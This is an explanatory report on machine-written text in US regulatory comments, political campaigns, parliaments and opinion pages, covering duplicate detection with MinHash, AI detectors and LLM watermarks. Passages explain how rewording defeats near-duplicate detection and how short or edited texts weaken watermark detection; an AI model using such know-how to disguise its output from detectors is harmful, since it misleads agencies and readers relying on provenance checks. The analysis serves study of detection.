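People at the South Coast agency thought the flood of emails had helped to sway the board. When a US federal agency writes a regulation, the number of comments is not supposed to matter. Under the notice-and-comment process set out in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency publishes its proposal, invites anyone to send "data, views, or arguments", and later publishes the final rule with its response to the comments. *Tax Regulations* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains that an agency must consider every relevant matter raised in the comments but need not change the rule in response to each one. Courts also expect the agency to answer all significant points, and can overturn a rule if it ignored one.

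Marcum and Paine, who both used to handle comments as federal officials, note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the Act does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. One letter that exposes an error in a cost estimate should therefore count for more than 100,000 letters that only ask the agency to withdraw the rule.

There is some evidence that the content of comments affects rules. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to examine 1,000 comments, each paired with a related provision of a final rule. Agencies had adopted wording from 26% of the comments paired with provisions they added after publishing the proposal, and from 11% of those paired with provisions they only modified. The rate for all comments must be much lower, because the sample included only comments that already matched part of a final rule.

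Large numbers of comments still take up staff time. On regulations.gov, the website most agencies use, Marcum and Paine counted an average of 46,000 published comments a year from 2000 to 2007 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. Most of that growth cannot be due to language models, since it began long before ChatGPT. Marcum and Paine attribute the growth to a small number of proposals that attract very large campaigns.

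High comment totals also make news, but they can be wrong. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on regulations.gov could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the total. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe testing this on a proposal with 310 comments. By the next day, the site showed more than a million. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a plan to change the rules for federal grants, but the agency had posted only 164,654. The government removed the question from the form after Marcum and Haddad publicised the problem, though the old totals remain on the site.

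### The net neutrality comments of 2017

The largest known case of fake comments also predates ChatGPT. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. It received about 22 million comments. The Pew Research Center found that only 6% were unique, and some texts arrived hundreds of thousands of times.

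In 2021 the New York attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign for repeal whose contractors were supposed to recruit real supporters. Most of the contractors faked people's consent instead, and the campaign submitted about 8.5 million comments under real names. Another 9.3 million comments supported net neutrality under made-up names, and one 19-year-old student submitted most of them with an automated program. Techdirt's *Fake Comments Are Plaguing Government Agencies And Nobody Much Seems To Care* (2018) reports that some comments used the names of dead people.

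Identical comments do not prove fraud, since thousands of members of an organisation may agree to send the same form letter. Pew's 6% figure therefore shows how little distinct text the FCC had to read, but not how many people really commented.

### How software finds copies

To find copies, software can measure how much wording two comments share. It splits each comment into overlapping sequences of, for example, three words, and calculates the Jaccard similarity:

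J = (number of sequences in both comments) / (number of sequences in at least one of them)

J is 1 if both comments contain exactly the same sequences and 0 if they share none. The table compares a form letter, "Please withdraw this rule because it will raise costs for small businesses in my town," with a lightly edited copy and two versions reworded the way a language model might.

| Comment | Sequences shared with the form letter | J |
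|---|---|---|
| "Please withdraw this rule because it will raise costs for small businesses in my county." | 12 of 14 | 0.86 |
| "I am writing to oppose the proposal, which would make it more expensive to run a small business." | 0 of 29 | 0 |
| "Small firms in my town already struggle with their bills, and this rule would add to them." | 1 of 27 | 0.04 |

The two reworded versions make the same objection, but they share no three-word sequence, so J between them is also 0. With a threshold of 0.7, the software would group the form letter with its copy and treat the other two as unrelated comments.

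Comparing every pair takes too long for a large collection, since a million comments form about 500 billion pairs. MinHash speeds this up by reducing each comment to a short list of numbers. To produce each number, it assigns every three-word sequence a fixed, effectively random value and keeps the lowest value in the comment. Every distinct sequence in two comments is equally likely to have the lowest value overall, and the comments keep the same value only if that sequence appears in both. The probability that their values match is therefore J.

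The software repeats the step with, say, 100 different numberings, and the share of matches gives an estimate of J. The form letter and its copy would match on about 86 of the 100 numbers. To avoid comparing all the lists, the software can divide each into 20 blocks of five numbers and compare two comments only if they share a whole block. The probability of that is

1 − (1 − J⁵)²⁰

which is over 99.99% for the copy and about two in a million for the last comment in the table.

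Spangher and colleagues used MinHash to search for near-duplicates among 10.8 million comments from regulations.gov. About 73% of the comments had none. The 424 largest groups of near-duplicates, each with at least 1,000 comments, contained 20% of all comments. The biggest group consisted of about 98,000 copies of one text, submitted in 2017 during a review of national monuments. The researchers warn that MinHash cannot recognise thoroughly reworded copies. If a campaign used a language model to reword each comment, its comments would be counted among the 73% and appear to come from thousands of independent people.

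### What the GAO found at the tax agency

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has already encountered this problem, according to the GAO's July 2026 report. In 2023 the agency proposed a rule on reporting transactions in digital assets such as cryptocurrency, and 44,821 comments on it are posted on regulations.gov. Some commenters said they had used AI. IRS officials told the GAO that a language model writes a different comment for each person even when the comments all make the same point, which makes duplicates harder to identify. The officials had no way to tell which comments a model had helped write.

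The IRS has software for finding near-duplicate comments but has used it for only about five proposed rules. Officials said it was sometimes slower than sorting comments by hand because uploading them took time. The software found duplicates among the comments on digital assets. Interest groups had given their members templates for another large set, 29,989 comments on a tax credit for clean hydrogen, and the software handles text based on templates well.

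The GAO's finding is based on what officials said about one rule, and the report does not estimate how many duplicates they missed or how much time they lost as a result. The officials said they had enough staff to process both sets of comments and that the volume of comments had not substantially changed the timetable for either rule.

The GAO recommended that the IRS adopt procedures for identifying, documenting and handling mass comments, including those written with AI. The Treasury disagreed, saying its existing guidelines drew on extensive experience with mass comments and were deliberately not prescriptive. The GAO answered that the IRS manual contains no specific guidance on the subject.

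The GAO is right that the IRS could prepare better. The IRS could write a procedure for when staff should use the software and how they should report the size of a campaign, rather than try to detect AI. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, suggests posting one representative copy of identical comments or reporting how many arrived. The Environmental Protection Agency does something similar. By Marcum and Haddad's count, it received 121,798 submissions on one water rule and posted 2,095, including 47 that each represented a mass campaign. ACUS also recommended in 2021 that agencies flag computer-generated comments, but such comments were easier to recognise then, before ChatGPT.

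### Grouping comments by argument

An agency could also group comments by what they argue. Both reworded letters in the table object to the cost for small businesses, so one answer would cover them. Spangher and colleagues built a system that uses a language model to break each comment into separate claims. Other programs then match those claims to provisions of the rule and to the agency's published responses. The system can identify comments that make the same point in different words.

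Grouping comments by argument cannot show whether two similar claims come from one campaign or from two strangers. This doesn't matter for answering the comments, but it does for measuring public support. The system also makes mistakes. In the net neutrality case, the FCC's final order cited individual comments, and an earlier researcher used those citations to establish about 1,200 links between comments and responses. The new system found 88% of them. Some of the original links were weak, so not every miss is an error, but an agency that overlooked even a few significant points could lose in court.

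At least seven federal agencies report using AI tools to help analyse comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. IRS officials said they would first have to assess whether such analysis satisfies the law. The Administrative Conference of the United States is studying how agencies process comments and asked the public for evidence in October 2026. *Notice & Comment*, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, reports that the project covers the use of contractors and AI tools.

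### How common machine-written comments are

Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of federal comments that a language model wrote. Weiss's Medicaid experiment showed that such comments could enter a consultation unnoticed, but it did not measure how often people send them.

The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* reports the results of running the detector Pangram on all 144 comments in two FCC proceedings, one on replacing old telephone networks and the other on satellite licensing. Pangram classified 131 comments as fully human and two as fully AI-generated, and found some sign of AI in the other 11. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the institute's post from prompts by its president, Scott Wallsten, as the post discloses at the top.

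These proceedings were a good test for the detector because the comments were long enough for Pangram to divide them into 13 passages on average. But they were unlikely to contain large numbers of machine-written comments, because most came from companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations, many of which employ lawyers to write them. The institute warns that AI is more likely to appear in mass campaigns.

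One of the 11 partly flagged comments, a filing by the satellite company Embratel, shows how professionals may use AI. Its passages on foreign ownership and licensing deadlines scored close to zero, while later passages on technical reporting mostly scored above 50%. The institute concludes that people wrote the core arguments and used AI for the routine parts. That is plausible, but standard legal phrases and numbered lists might also look machine-written to a detector, and only the filing's drafting history could show which explanation is correct.

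A company that sells detection software, and so benefits from finding more AI use, reported a much higher share, about 30%, for comments on an Education Department hearing. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how long the comments were and whether it includes AI-polished text. Even if it is correct, it doesn't contradict the FCC result, because members of the public may use chatbots far more than telecommunications lawyers do.

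DOCKET, a dataset that Spangher and colleagues compiled, is large enough to replace these scattered figures with a proper estimate. It contains 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026, though 30.6 million of them went to the FCC. The researchers studied who comments, on what, and how agencies respond, and did not try to identify machine-written comments. But millions of the comments predate ChatGPT, so they could serve as a baseline for the excess-word method that Kobak and colleagues used on biomedical abstracts. The analysis would have to exclude form letters, since one campaign with 98,000 copies could make any word in its letter appear to surge in use. It would also have to compare comments on similar proposals, because their vocabulary depends on what an agency is regulating.

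### Whether language models widen access

Machine-written comments are not necessarily a problem. Many people never comment because proposed rules are long and technical, and companies with legal departments have an advantage. In *Whose voice counts?*, Arsenault and Kreps (2026) tested whether a language model helps by asking people to write a mock comment on a policy proposal, some with a model's help and some without. Reviewers then rated the comments.

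People with access to the model found writing easier, and reviewers rated their comments higher. Both effects appeared at all levels of education. The model did not make people feel they understood the policy better, and education remained the strongest predictor of understanding, according to Arsenault and Kreps's summary of the study.

Less-educated participants did not benefit more than others, so the model did not narrow the gap in quality. Arsenault and Kreps argue that the model could still widen access, because officials may take a comment seriously only if it reaches a certain standard. If graduates' comments mostly meet that standard already, an equal improvement for everyone will mainly help non-graduates reach it.

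However, this works only if officials keep the same standard. They may learn to discount polished comments, just as good writing in admissions essays became a weaker sign of ability. The experiment asked people to write a comment, so it can't show whether someone who has never written to an agency would start. A person who submits a fluent argument she doesn't understand also gains little influence, because she did not choose what it says.

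Spangher and colleagues also studied what models might contribute when people leave the content to them. They asked several models to comment on 558 proposals and compared the results with real comments. Depending on the model and prompt, only about 18% to 33% of the models' claims matched a point that a real commenter made. The table shows how GPT-5 mini's claims differed from people's.

| Type of claim | People | GPT-5 mini |
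|---|---|---|
| Opposes the proposal outright | 30.4% | 5.1% |
| Concerns procedure | 15.7% | 60.3% |
| Draws on personal experience | 5.8% | 0.8% |

When models did address the same point as a real commenter, most of them agreed least often with trade unions. Telling a model to write as a union representative changed its position more than its arguments. The researchers attributed this to missing information.

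These models had only the proposal and, in some versions, a few facts or sample comments. A shopkeeper who tells a chatbot about her own costs gives it details these models lacked, and newer models may also do better. But the results suggest that people who ask for a comment without supplying details of their own will mostly send the agency cautious, procedural objections, which agencies already get plenty of from lawyers.

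### The Comment Integrity and Management Act

Clay Higgins, a Republican from Louisiana, introduced the *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (H.R. 9643) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill would require federal agencies to check each electronic comment at the moment of submission and verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human being submitted it. Agencies would also have to identify mass comments where practicable and publicly label them as such.

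The bill defines a mass comment as part of an organised submission of many "identical, or substantively identical" comments under different names. A computer-generated comment is one whose substance comes primarily from software. The main deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law:

| Body | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Management and Budget | Issue guidance on checking for humans and on finding and labelling mass comments | 240 days |
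| Each agency | Adopt a policy on posting and considering computer-generated and mass comments | 1 year |
| Each agency | Update its websites and systems | 18 months |
| GAO | Report on how common computer-generated comments are, how to identify them and how they affect rulemaking | 2 years |

The original bill also let agencies post a single sample of a mass comment with the number of copies received. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), offered by the committee's chair, James Comer, drops that option. Both versions call mass comments "a vital part of the regulatory process" and state that the bill does not affect how agencies consider them.

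The House oversight committee approved an amended bill by 24 votes to 19 on 22 July 2026, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) records no later action. The vote split along party lines, with Republicans in favour, according to the congressional tracker Legis1, although Higgins said he had changed the text to address Democrats' concerns. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

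A similar bill got through committee more easily in 2024, winning approval two days after its introduction, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2024) reported. The House passed it by voice vote that May, but it did not become law. Its statement of purpose, printed in the Congressional Record's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* (2024), was identical to the other bill's.

The main requirement, checking that a human submitted the comment, would stop simple programs like the student's in 2017. It would not show who wrote the text or whether the named person agreed to it, so a campaign worker could still paste machine-written letters into the form under stolen names. The check might also block a platform that automatically forwards letters its users have approved.

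The definition of a computer-generated comment sensibly depends on substance, so it would not cover a resident's own argument reworded by a chatbot. But agencies would have trouble applying it, because detectors mainly judge wording. The definition of a mass comment covers letters that are identical in substance even if they are reworded, but an agency would also need evidence that someone had organised them. In the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026), Comer describes the challenge as managing "mostly identical" comments. Software can already group those, but the IRS has trouble with letters that differ.

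### Should agencies ignore who wrote a comment?

Agencies have good reason to judge comments only on their substance. If a comment shows that an agency has counted the same benefit twice, the agency needs to fix the error whether a lawyer or a chatbot found it. IRS officials say the law requires them to consider every unique comment, including AI-generated comments. Regulations.gov accepts anonymous comments, so agencies already assess many arguments without knowing who made them.

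Screening out comments suspected of being AI-written would also remove some written by people. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of human-written passages under 50 words. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged about 1,100 of the 44,821 comments on digital assets if all of them had been human-written and that short. An agency that discarded those comments could miss a significant point and give opponents grounds to challenge the rule in court.

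The argument is weaker for comments that report personal experience. If a patient writes that she lost her health insurance because of an earlier rule, her comment is evidence only if she exists and her account is true. An agency that wants to rely on it should contact her, whether or not AI was involved.

Judging comments on substance alone also does not protect agencies from a flood of distinct arguments. Suppose a company that wanted to delay a rule used a model to write 5,000 different objections. At ten minutes each, an official would need more than 800 hours, or about 20 working weeks, to assess them. The agency could not safely discard them as machine-written, since some might be valid. Agencies would need faster ways to sort arguments, and courts might have to accept shorter answers to weak ones.

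People will also have a reason to submit fake comments as long as journalists and politicians treat the totals as a measure of public opinion. Even genuine comments are a poor measure of it, because they come only from people who chose to write or whom a campaign reached. An agency that wants to know how many people support a rule would learn more by surveying a random sample.

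## Campaign pages, parliamentary texts and opinion articles

Politicians and commentators also publish text under their own names, and several recent studies have measured how much of it comes from a language model. There is seldom any doubt that the named person exists and allowed publication, but it is less clear who wrote the text and how closely the named person read it.

### Campaign websites, posts and emails

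Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, studied 12,977 candidates for US offices, from mayor to senator, between 2023 and 2025. They ran Pangram on whatever text they could find on campaign websites, in posts on X and in an archive of campaign emails. They counted a text as detected if Pangram labelled it "AI" or "Mixed", so the figures include texts partly written by a person.

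| Channel | Texts | Candidates | Average length | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 12,206 | 6,511 | 536 tokens | 7.5% |
| Posts on X | 15,714 | 696 | 125 tokens | 8.2% |
| Emails | 2,076 | 289 | 662 tokens | 3.7% |

The figure for X is the least certain. Pangram needs at least 70 tokens, or about 50 words, so the researchers left out shorter posts. A standard post on X has at most 280 characters, usually fewer than 50 words, so this rule probably removed most of what candidates posted. The 8.2% covers only unusually long posts by 696 of the more than 4,000 people whose accounts the researchers had found. These posts average just under 100 words, and Pangram works best on texts longer than that.

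The low figure for emails may reflect whose emails the archive holds more than how campaigns write them. For the 130 candidates with material from all three channels, the researchers averaged the AI scores of each candidate's content, including images. On a scale from 0 to 1, emails scored 0.057, about twice as high as websites (0.027), and X scored 0.071.

For state senate candidates, the same kind of score rose from 0.024 in 2023 to 0.055 in 2024 and 0.089 in 2025. For the US House it reached 0.135 in 2025, but only 12 candidates ran that year, all in special elections. The researchers collected the websites after the elections and could not tell when a candidate had last changed a page. If some candidates from 2023 have since had a chatbot rewrite their pages, the real increase was steeper.

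Incumbents' scores were about 20% lower than challengers', possibly because incumbents reuse pages from earlier campaigns. Candidates with more money had slightly higher scores, which counts against the idea that campaigns mainly use AI because they can't afford staff.

The study's main weakness is that it has no control group of campaign texts from before ChatGPT. The researchers used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to recover lost sites, and could have used it to test Pangram on pages from 2018 or 2020. Their claim that about 97% of candidates used some AI is also misleading, because it counts every candidate with a score above zero, and Pangram hardly ever scores a text at exactly zero.

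A search of all the website text found only one campaign site that disclosed using AI, with a statement that it contained "content created with artificial intelligence". Spending reports were also of little help in identifying AI-written text. Of 129 candidates who had reported paying for AI tools, only about half had any content that the detectors flagged, and most of the tools were for outreach or logistics rather than writing.

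### Parliaments and Congress

Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, examined 4,209 written statements from the UK Parliament and 13,565 motions from the Swedish one, all from 2021 or later. They built their own classifier for each language. It gives every word and pair of words a weight, positive if machine texts use it more and negative if people do, and adds them up:

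score = constant + Σ (weight × number of occurrences)

A text with a score of zero or more counts as machine-written. Because the score is a plain sum, anyone can see which words produced the result, which is impossible with Pangram. To train the classifiers, the researchers had a model summarise 1,400 older texts from each country, then had models write full texts from the summaries. This imitates a politician who gives a chatbot a few key points.

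The classifiers tested each text as a whole and then paragraph by paragraph. The earliest period in the table predates ChatGPT, so any detection of machine-written text in that period is almost certainly an error.

| Share of texts detected | UK, 2021 | UK, January–April 2026 | Sweden, 2021–22 | Sweden, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text as a whole | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.03% | 6.5% |
| At least one paragraph | 2.4% | 15.5% | 1.0% | 9.4% |

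After allowing for the errors, about 13% of the British statements and 8.5% of the Swedish motions contained a machine-written paragraph in the latest period. The Swedish increase is well supported, since it was steady and the whole-text figure for 2025–26 probably represents well over a hundred motions. The British whole-text figure was still 0.2% in 2025, and the jump to 2.1% probably comes from fewer than ten statements. The Swedish figures leave out motions under 2,000 characters, about half of the total.

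Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* also reports no significant difference between parties. The headline fits Sweden better than Britain, where ministers normally issue the written statements and civil servants help to draft them.

In the blog post *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker ran Pangram on the US Congressional Record since January 2023, using free access from the company. He reports that AI largely wrote about 3% of floor speeches and 26% of "extensions of remarks", written additions that members never deliver aloud. Many of these congratulate or commemorate someone, and they are among the most formulaic texts in politics. Decker did not check how often Pangram flags ones written before ChatGPT. But congressional offices do use these tools. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that both chambers have approved chatbots for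 official work, and that members and staff use them for speeches, news releases and even amendments.

### Government documents in the United States and China

Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, tested whether published documents can reveal how far governments have adopted AI, since official disclosures are often late or incomplete. They ran Pangram, whose maker partly funded the work, on 3,068 documents from four American and six Chinese sources and measured the average share of each document that it flagged. This share was close to zero for every source in 2021, but by early 2026 it was 5% for the American sources (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%) and 7% for the Chinese ones (2% to 12%).

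China's internet regulator, which writes many of the country's rules on AI, had one of the highest figures, 13%. The US Army journal *Military Review* had 10%. The White House science office and a sample of AI-related documents from the *Federal Register*, the US government's official gazette, showed no sign of AI use. Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest that AI use is concentrated closer to policymaking in China than in the United States.

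The evidence for that contrast is thin. The White House office contributed only five documents in 2026. The Chinese regulator's documents include news and commentary as well as rules, and the fully flagged example the researchers print is an essay praising a new policy. Pangram has also had little independent testing in Chinese. Atkinson and O'Bryan call the work a pilot and advise against confident claims about single documents.

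### Opinion articles

Opinion articles have the best control, which is the set published before December 2022. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* covers 44,803 opinion articles from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, published between August 2022 and September 2025. The detector Pangram flagged 5 of the 5,029 articles in the control set (0.1%) and 3.4% of those from 2025. Two of the researchers work for Pangram, but a detector biased towards finding AI would also have flagged more of the early articles.

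In the summer of 2025, Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion articles in these papers and 0.7% of their news articles. It labelled most of the flagged opinion articles "Mixed". Guest authors such as politicians and executives wrote most of them, while the rate for experienced columnists was below 0.5%. Guests work outside the newsroom, and many have assistants who may have used a language model.

The researchers also checked whether 200 flagged articles, each from a different American newspaper, disclosed AI use. Seven did, and 186 of the newspapers had no public policy on AI use.

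beSpacific's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026) reproduces the results of a smaller count from August 2026, in which the news site Semafor ran Pangram on 310 guest articles from the same three papers. Pangram labelled 10 as AI, meaning it attributed at least 80% of the text to a model, and found 40 more partly machine-written. The combined share, 16%, is more than three times the 2025 figure, but the two aren't directly comparable because the earlier one included regular columnists.

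### Speechwriters and responsibility

These figures do not show that politicians have stopped saying what they think. If a chatbot now drafts a senator's tribute to a retiring fire chief, where an aide used to, voters can still hold the senator to the words. On this view, what matters is whether the politician read the text, agrees with it and will answer for it. American law on broadcast advertising already takes a similar approach. A candidate for federal office must state in her own radio and television advertisements that she approves the message, but she does not have to say who wrote it.

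*The Wall Street Journal* applied a similar test in August 2026, after the investor Stanley Druckenmiller confirmed that he had used AI to write an article criticising the Treasury Secretary. Its opinion editor, Paul Gigot, said the question was whether an article "reflects an author's original argument" and whether the author has the standing to make it. *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed* (Nover, 2026) reports that the newspaper did not add a disclosure. Semafor's *The AI writing taboo begins to fade following WSJ op-ed* (2026) notes that junior staff and public relations firms have long written such articles for well-known people.

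The comparison with a speechwriter is imperfect, because a good speechwriter also knows the politician's positions, checks the facts and can explain later where a claim came from. If an office publishes a model's draft unread, nobody has done any of this. Russell and colleagues checked 100 news articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 100 that it had labelled human. They found invented or false claims in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second. Most of these articles were not political, but a campaign page that nobody checks could have the same problem.

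Decker found that within each party in Congress, machine-written remarks were more socially progressive than other remarks, by about 30% of the gap between the parties. This may be a sign of inattention, since members who read every draft closely might have corrected it. But Decker used another language model to score the texts, and he suspects that the difference comes from the models' style and the kinds of occasion for which offices use them. He found no effect on the content of substantive bills.

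### What readers infer from prose

Critics of the speechwriter argument reply that readers learn about an author from the writing. Deciding what to stress and leave out takes judgement, and working on a difficult passage shows that the author cared about it. A letter of condolence matters mainly because someone took the trouble to write it. *AI commentaries are an abomination* (Kennedy, 2026) quotes the media scholar Michael Socolow, who objects that machine-written articles make the *Journal*'s opinion section "fungible", an industrial product that needs no human involvement.

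Spiers argues in *On The Wall Street Journal's A.I.-Written Op-ed* that good writing matters most for people without power. Editors will publish a billionaire because of his name, but an unknown writer has to persuade them with her prose. If anyone can produce a polished submission, editors may rely even more on reputation.

Gueorguieva and colleagues cite an experiment by Matthew Dempsey in which voters rated a candidate as less authentic and less trustworthy when campaign material disclosed the use of AI. This shows that voters react to the label, but not that they can judge sincerity from the prose. They might also react badly to a label saying that a paid consultant wrote the page. Researchers could test whether voters object to AI in particular or to delegation in general by giving separate groups the same text with different labels, naming the candidate, a speechwriter or a model as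 the writer.

The argument about effort is also weaker where staff already did the writing, as they did for many tributes and ministerial statements. It is strongest when a text claims a personal experience or feeling, such as a candidate's account of her childhood or grief. If she promises to cut a tax, whether she means to keep the promise matters far more than whether she wrote it herself.

### False positives and naming individuals

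Political prose is full of stock phrases, but Suvanto and colleagues' classifier correctly detected a machine-written sentence about the government working with partners "to promote peace and stability", which any foreign ministry might have written in 2015. One of the strongest clues in these texts is that models tend to write "United Kingdom" where people write "UK". If a department told its staff to spell out the name, their writing would look more like a machine's.

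The controls suggest that stock phrases cause few errors when a detector judges a whole document, but the error rate is higher when one flagged paragraph is enough to flag the document. In 2023 the paragraph test flagged 4.4% of British statements. At the 2021 error rate, about half of those flags would have been false, so a flag alone was poor grounds for accusing a minister of using AI. By early 2026 the false share would have fallen to about 13%, because AI use had become more common.

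Even a correct flag doesn't show that the named politician used AI. An assistant, a civil servant or a consultant may have written the text, possibly without telling anyone they used a model. Some companies build websites for many campaigns, and if one of them supplied machine-written text, a detector would flag all its clients' sites. A human author can also trigger a flag by quoting someone else's machine-written statement. Russell and colleagues found an article containing such a quotation, though Pangram still labelled it human.

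Semafor named two guest authors whose articles Pangram had flagged, one of whom did not respond. The other, a university leader whose article had scored 100%, said he had based it on his own thinking and used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar. He pointed out that English was not his first language and that detectors may be biased against such writers. If his account is right, he had adopted every word, and the 100% score understated his part in the work. He would still have broken *The Washington Post*'s rule, which requires guests to confirm that they did not use AI or editing software to create or alter their text.

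The damage from an accusation also depends on who is accused. Fortune (2026) describes a novelist who kept her readers despite Pangram results she disputed, and other accused authors whose careers suffered. It adds that an investor like Druckenmiller has no fans to lose. A first-time candidate has neither a loyal readership nor a billionaire's standing, and an opponent could use a detector score against her days before an election. Gueorguieva and colleagues avoid this risk by publishing only totals for groups of candidates.

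### Disclosure rules and their gaps

Gueorguieva and colleagues count 26 American states that passed laws on AI in election material between 2019 and 2025. Texas and Minnesota prohibit some content, and the other 24 require a label. Nearly all the laws target "materially deceptive" content, a standard written with deepfakes in mind. In Oregon, for example, the test is whether the content would give someone a materially different impression than the original image or recording would. That test cannot be applied to a policy page that a chatbot wrote from scratch, because there is no original to compare it with.

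At least nine of the laws are not explicitly limited to deception, so they might also cover content that isn't deceptive. But the researchers do not separate laws that cover text from those that cover only images, audio or video, and they say there has been no litigation to establish which uses count. Most of the laws also apply only in the last 30 to 120 days before an election, while a campaign website may be online for a year. A federal bill from October 2026 would require labels on simulated or altered audio and video of candidates, but not on text.

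Campaign spending rules can also miss AI use. Washington State makes campaigns report whom they paid, and how much, for advertisements that use synthetic media. A candidate who writes her website with a free chatbot has nothing to report, and one who hires a consultant may not know that the consultant used AI. Gueorguieva and colleagues recommend that campaigns itemise their spending on AI and state its purpose, but this would help only with paid tools.

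Disclosing AI use in legislators' own texts is mostly voluntary. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, recommends labelling AI-assisted documents with the tool and version. The British government's guidance tells officials to label AI-generated content where possible. Neither is binding. Suvanto and colleagues found no disclosure in any of the texts they searched. According to Fanning (2026), in *Did AI write that speech?*, a bill introduced in New York in September 2026 would require state lawmakers to disclose when they use AI to draft floor speeches.

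Newspapers have stricter rules but apply them unevenly. *The New York Times* prohibits AI in "developing and drafting guest essays", yet Pangram flagged 12 of its guest articles in Semafor's one-month sample, 11 of them only in part. The *Financial Times* bans AI from the writing process. Axios' *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* (2026) reports that when readers questioned a Harvard professor's column in August 2026, the *Financial Times* added a note saying that AI had shortened a longer draft. *The Wall Street Journal* added no note to an article whose author said he writes everything with AI, which is a more extensive use.

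State election laws have had no clear effect on how much campaigns use AI. Gueorguieva and colleagues compared candidates before and after a law took effect and found no difference overall, but a small decrease among federal candidates. A simpler comparison of the same data found slightly more AI content in states with such laws. The lack of a clear effect is unsurprising if the laws do not apply to most of the text in the study.

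Wider labelling duties would face the same problem as the journals' rules, since disclosing AI use may lose a candidate votes. Voters might also learn little from the labels. If most offices use chatbots for routine drafting, most texts would carry the same label, whether a chatbot was used to correct the spelling or to choose the policy. Voters would learn more from a statement that the candidate had read and approved the page, although it would be no easier to check.

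## Evidence from the model's maker: watermarks, account records and labelling law

Readers who doubt a campaign page or an opinion article usually have only the text to go on, but the company whose model wrote it may have better evidence. It can watermark the model's output with a hidden statistical pattern that it can recognise later. It also has records of who used the model and what they asked for. Both kinds of evidence are created when the text is written, so they don't depend on how machine-like the prose sounds.

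### How a text watermark works

Kirchenbauer and colleagues described the best-known design in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. The watermark intervenes just before the program picks a token:

1. A secret key and the preceding text set a random number generator.
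2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a favoured "green" list and a "red" list, for example half and half.
3. The program adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every green token.
4. It picks a token using the new probabilities, then makes a new split for the next one.

If two words are equally likely, one green and one red, and δ is 2, the green word's odds rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, raising its probability from 50% to 88%. But a red word that starts with a probability of 99% keeps at least 93%. The watermark therefore builds up where several words are plausible, and is faint in names, figures and stock phrases.

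Anyone with the key can later repeat the splits and count the green tokens. People who write without the key will hit the green list about half the time, whatever their style. For a text of T tokens and a green list that makes up a share γ of the vocabulary, the test is:

z = (number of green tokens − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The result, z, is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green tokens exceeds chance. If half the vocabulary is green, an unwatermarked 200-token text should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.07. If it contains 130, z is 30/7.07, or 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a threshold of 4, which human text exceeds about three times in 100,000. If people had written all of ICLR's 76,139 reviews, such a test would have wrongly flagged about two.

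The same 65% share of green tokens is much weaker evidence in a short text.

| Text | Tokens | z if 65% are green | z if a person wrote half the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 25 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 60-word comment | 80 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 150-word letter | 200 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 350-word review | 470 | 6.5 | 3.3 |

At a threshold of 4, both kinds of short comment would normally go undetected. An agency could lower the threshold to 2.33 and catch nearly two-thirds of the 60-word comments, but it would wrongly flag one human comment in a hundred. The last column assumes that the human half is a single block. Edits scattered through the text weaken the watermark more, because changing one word also changes the split for the next word.

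As with the hidden phrases at ICML, a person who writes like a chatbot is no more likely to be wrongly flagged. But the formula treats tokens as independent, and a phrase that occurs 20 times gives the same result each time, so a well-designed detector counts it once.

### Google's SynthID-Text

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, changes only how the program draws a token from the model's probabilities, without raising any word's score. As *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) describes, the program first draws candidate tokens in the usual way, and may draw the same token more than once. It then uses secret keys and the preceding few tokens to assign each candidate a 0 or a 1 for every round of a knockout tournament. In each match, a 1 beats a 0 and chance decides ties. The overall winner becomes the next token.

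Suppose a letter could equally well call the new water charges "high" or "steep", and that the tournament has a single match. Half the time the program draws the same word twice, and the winner is as likely to have a 0 as a 1. Otherwise the candidates differ, and 75% of the time at least one has a 1, so the winner does too. Overall, the probability that the winner has a 1 is 62.5%. A detector with the keys averages these values over the whole text. The average is about 0.5 for human writing and higher for marked text.

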